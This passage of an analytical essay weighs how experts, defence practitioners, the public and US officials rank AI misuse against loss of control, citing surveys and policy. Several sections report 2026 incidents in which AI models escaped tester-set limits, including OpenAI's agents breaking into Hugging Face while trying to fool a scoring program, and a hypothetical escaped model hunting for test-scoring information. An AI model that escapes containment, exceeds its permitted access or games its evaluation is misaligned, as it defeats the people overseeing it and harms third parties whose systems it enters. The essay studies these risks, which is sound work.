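| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 21 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at hacking | No | 21.5 per cent | 12 per cent |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes | No person does | About 17 per cent | 9 per cent |
| A race between developers or states | No | 16.6 per cent | 7 per cent |

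"Weapons and cyberattacks" is close to misuse, and AI pursuing its own goals is close to loss of control. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21 per cent for the first and about 17 per cent for the second. The difference could be noise, because the margin of error for the first figure runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, which includes 17. The estimates also came from different, though overlapping, groups, since 84 panel members claimed expertise in the first risk and 125 in the second.

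The second row mixes the two categories. Saeri and colleagues explain that a system's dangerous capabilities could cause mass harm through misuse, through goals that conflict with people's, or by accident. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous if a criminal uses it or if it escapes a test. Experts gave this mixed category the highest figure, perhaps because the harm can happen in more ways.

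All 272 experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8 per cent, followed by concentration of power (23.5 per cent), large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1 per cent), and dangerous capabilities (21.6 per cent). Picking three of the 24 risks at random would give each one 12.5 per cent, so experts picked weapons and cyberattacks about twice as often as chance would produce. The 26.8 per cent therefore doesn't mean that AI experts worry much less about misuse than the 72 per cent of practitioners.

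If intent strongly affected the experts' concern, deliberate risks should have ranked higher for concern than for severity. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top for both. The clearest mismatch was overreliance on AI, a mostly unintended harm, which ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity. This is weak evidence against a large intent effect among these experts, because they picked their main concerns from all 24 risks but rated severity only in their own fields. Comparing the two lists also couldn't reveal the effect if intent made misuse look more damaging, since that would have raised the severity ratings too.

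The estimates are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts on a danger often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and that worried people may be more willing to join such a panel. Both effects should inflate the estimates for both risks, so they matter less for comparing the risks than for judging either one. However, although no one on the panel doubted that people can build weapons, some members doubted that current AI can have goals of its own. The panel therefore disagreed about whether this form of loss of control was possible, as well as how likely it was.

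The MIT panel isn't fully independent of the practitioner survey, because Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, is also one of the MIT study's many contributing authors.

### What the public thinks

Public opinion is harder to judge because pollsters often ask about AI and national security without asking people to compare dangers. When Gallup asked Americans how AI would affect the quality of five areas of military operations, more expected improvement than decline in detecting threats, analysing intelligence, and using weapons safely and efficiently. In one scenario Gallup described, 53 per cent supported the United States developing AI-enabled weapons and 32 per cent opposed it. Older people, men and Republicans were more likely than younger people, women and Democrats to support using such weapons.

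People may support American AI weapons because they fear rivals, trust the technology or hope that fewer soldiers will die, so their support doesn't show that they fear a Chinese weapon more than a malfunction. Between 20 and 32 per cent of people, depending on the area, said they didn't know whether AI would help or harm military operations. When so many people have no settled view, the wording of a question can easily determine which danger seems worse.

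A poll could compare the two concerns directly by asking people how they would divide $100 million between stopping foreign governments from using AI as a weapon and keeping AI systems under their developers' control. Pollsters would also need to ask how likely people thought each danger was and how many people it would kill. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether people who gave more to the first effort thought rivals were the bigger danger or reacted more strongly to malice.

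### Is it riskier to be slow or to be wrong?

The US government has taken a clearer position than the practitioners. According to the AI strategy that its Department of War (the Pentagon) adopted in January 2026, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what the people responsible for it want. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomy in weapons and to bring the most advanced AI models into use faster.

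The Pentagon's statement weighs falling behind against a failure of its own systems, which is close to the choice between misuse and loss of control. But it doesn't reveal whether officials are reacting to malice. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the Pentagon could spend three more months testing an air defence system. The tests would cut the chance of a disastrous malfunction from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, and a malfunction would kill 500 people. Meanwhile the delay would raise the chance of a successful enemy attack by 1 percentage point, and an attack would kill 800. In expected lives,

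- testing saves 0.02 × 500 = 10
- the delay costs 0.01 × 800 = 8

The tests are worth the delay. An official who gives double weight to deaths caused by an enemy would count the harm from the delay as 16 and skip the tests. A second official, who weighs all deaths equally but thinks the delay would raise the chance of an attack by 2 points, would also arrive at 16. Both could sincerely write the sentence in the Pentagon's strategy, so we would need the estimates behind it to tell them apart.

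Some evidence supports the second official's reasoning, and a government can worry about its rivals' AI without exaggerating their malice. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. With a gap that small, even a short delay could end the United States' lead. They also describe a July 2026 investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde, which reported a proposal for Russia to trade combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity.

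However, neither point shows that moving faster is safer. A small gap also means that any hasty mistake involves a powerful system, and an unreliable weapon may not help in a war. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, warn in the survey's foreword that military algorithms fail "exactly where the data is dirtiest" and when the stakes are highest. If they are right, some of the testing that the strategy treats as a burden would also make the forces better at fighting.

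The government sometimes puts caution before speed. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a rule to keep AI out of any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The rule is a precaution against the country's own systems, and it matches what 96 per cent of the practitioners wanted. The committee left out a separate proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

Official lists of threats also don't fully match practitioners' fears. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes the annual assessment that the intelligence agencies presented to the Senate in March. The assessment covers AI in combat and economic competition but not disinformation, the second most common fear in the practitioner survey. Disinformation is usually deliberate, so intent evidently isn't enough to put a danger on the government's list.

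### A rival's accident

A rival could also lose control of its own AI, a danger that fits under neither rivals' misuse nor American loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list several incidents from July and August 2026 in which AI models broke through limits set by their testers. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face, disclosures by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a WIRED report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also escaped containment.

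An American company that found such a model in its network might easily take it for a Chinese government attack. Suppose that, of every 100 intrusions traced to Chinese computers, 90 are deliberate and 10 come from AI systems that have escaped a test. In one of them, the intruder ignores valuable files and searches for information about how a test is scored. If an escaped system is nine times as likely as a spy to behave this way, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is

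90 / (90 + 10 × 9) = 50 per cent

Investigators who didn't know that AI systems could escape would probably never consider the second explanation. They would treat an even chance as a near certainty, and might recommend retaliation for something that no official in Beijing had ordered or known about.

Practitioners seem to recognise part of this danger. In the survey, 54 per cent said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7 per cent said it would reduce it. Sixty-one per cent wanted the United States to seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. But when respondents rated about six ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, they had the least confidence in international coordination, which scored well below testing and technical safeguards.

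That ranking makes sense for preventing an escape, since a laboratory can test its own models without asking another country. But after an escape, only the government or company responsible can quickly explain what happened, and the explanation only helps if the other side believes it. Mauro quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who at the survey's launch in September urged American officials to discuss AI in detail with China, including its use in nuclear and other military systems. A treaty against AI weapons would be hard to verify. Exchanging information about accidents requires much less, because neither side has to give up a weapon and both benefit if a malfunction doesn't start a conflict.

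### What officials did after the break-in at Hugging Face

The survey closed on 15 July, too early to show how these incidents changed practitioners' minds. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July, but respondents are very unlikely to have known about it, because OpenAI didn't disclose the attack until 21 July. The survey's lead author therefore isn't quite right to say in the press release that all the incidents happened after the survey closed.

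She is sure that the incidents would have influenced the results, though it isn't obvious how. They made loss of control seem less speculative, which might have moved some people towards the fourth option. They also showed that AI can carry out a real attack from start to finish, which is just as alarming to anyone who fears hackers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make the second point when they ask what will happen once "an actual adversary", rather than a "confused" model chasing a test score, uses these abilities.

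It is fair to ask what an enemy could do with similar agents, because an enemy could choose the most damaging targets, while OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to fool a scoring program. But the question also turns an accident into a reason to fear enemies. If every failure of control counts as evidence of what an attacker could do, but attacks don't count as evidence of what an uncontrolled system could do, misuse will seem to become the bigger danger whatever happens. A successful attack by criminals using AI should also count as evidence of what the same system might do if nobody were directing it.

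Officials mostly treated the break-in as a company's failure. Members of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. California sued in November. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies warned in an open letter that AI could soon advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

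Authorities take these steps after an industrial accident to find out who was careless. They would have responded very differently if a foreign intelligence service had broken into Hugging Face. That difference doesn't prove that officials feel less strongly about a failure than an attack, because their options also differ. A House subcommittee can ask an American company for a briefing, and a state can take it to court, but neither step is much use against foreign spies or a Chinese company whose model escapes. To tell whether officials took the break-in less seriously because nobody intended it, one would have to compare it with an intentional attack by another American company.

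### Does the intent gap explain the ranking?

Practitioners might have ranked misuse first because they react more strongly to malice. At least three other explanations fit their answers, and more than one may be true.

Misuse may simply come sooner than loss of control. Among the specialists who answered the survey's section on chemical and biological weapons, 33 per cent said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons, and another 37 per cent expected it to do so within two or three years. Only 25 people answered that section, but the 42 who answered the one on cybersecurity held similar views about hacking. Of those 42, 92 per cent thought AI agents can already find software flaws on their own. By contrast, respondents' median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field was 2032. Someone who expects misuse this year and loss of control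 in the 2030s has good reason to deal with misuse first.

The MIT results are consistent with this. When experts had to consider the same five-year period for both dangers, their estimates for the two were only about four percentage points apart. If the practitioners had also considered the same period for both, they might have ranked the dangers closer together. But the two groups differ in so many other ways that this is only a suggestion.

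Practitioners' jobs may also explain the ranking. Armies and intelligence agencies exist to deal with adversaries, and the MIT panel rated national security as one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. People who work there would naturally name the danger they are responsible for handling. Respondents also said there is no framework or process for acting on signs that humans are losing control of AI. An official may hesitate to call something a top threat to national security when no agency is responsible for stopping it.

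One weakness of this explanation is that the institutions may reflect the same bias. Governments might have built large agencies to face enemies and small ones to prevent accidents partly because voters and leaders react more strongly to malice. An official with no personal bias could then rank threats according to his job, and his ranking would still reflect an old intent gap. The answers about nuclear weapons suggest that an official's job doesn't fully determine how he ranks threats, because people in the same profession feared errors most when asked about their own systems.

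The third possibility is that practitioners expect misuse to kill more people than loss of control. Their estimates of loss of control and catastrophe are consistent with this, but nobody can check it without an estimate for misuse. Even that estimate wouldn't settle the matter, because harm magnification could have inflated the number of deaths they expected from misuse.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the harm the same and change only its cause. They could tell everyone about an AI system that shut down hospital computers in an American city and killed 200 people, and that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of happening again. Each participant would read one of four versions:

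| | Someone used the AI to cause the harm | Developers lost control of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese agents attacked the hospitals | A Chinese company's system escaped |
| American | American criminals attacked the hospitals | An American company's system escaped |

Participants would then say how much the government should spend to prevent a repeat. A difference between the columns would show the effect of intent, and a difference between the rows would show the effect of rivalry. The practitioner survey combined the two in the phrase "adversarial misuse". If participants favored spending more on both Chinese cases but made little distinction between an attack and an escape, they would be reacting mainly to China. Officials would then risk worrying too little about American criminals as well as American accidents, which is a different mistake from the one the intent gap predicts.
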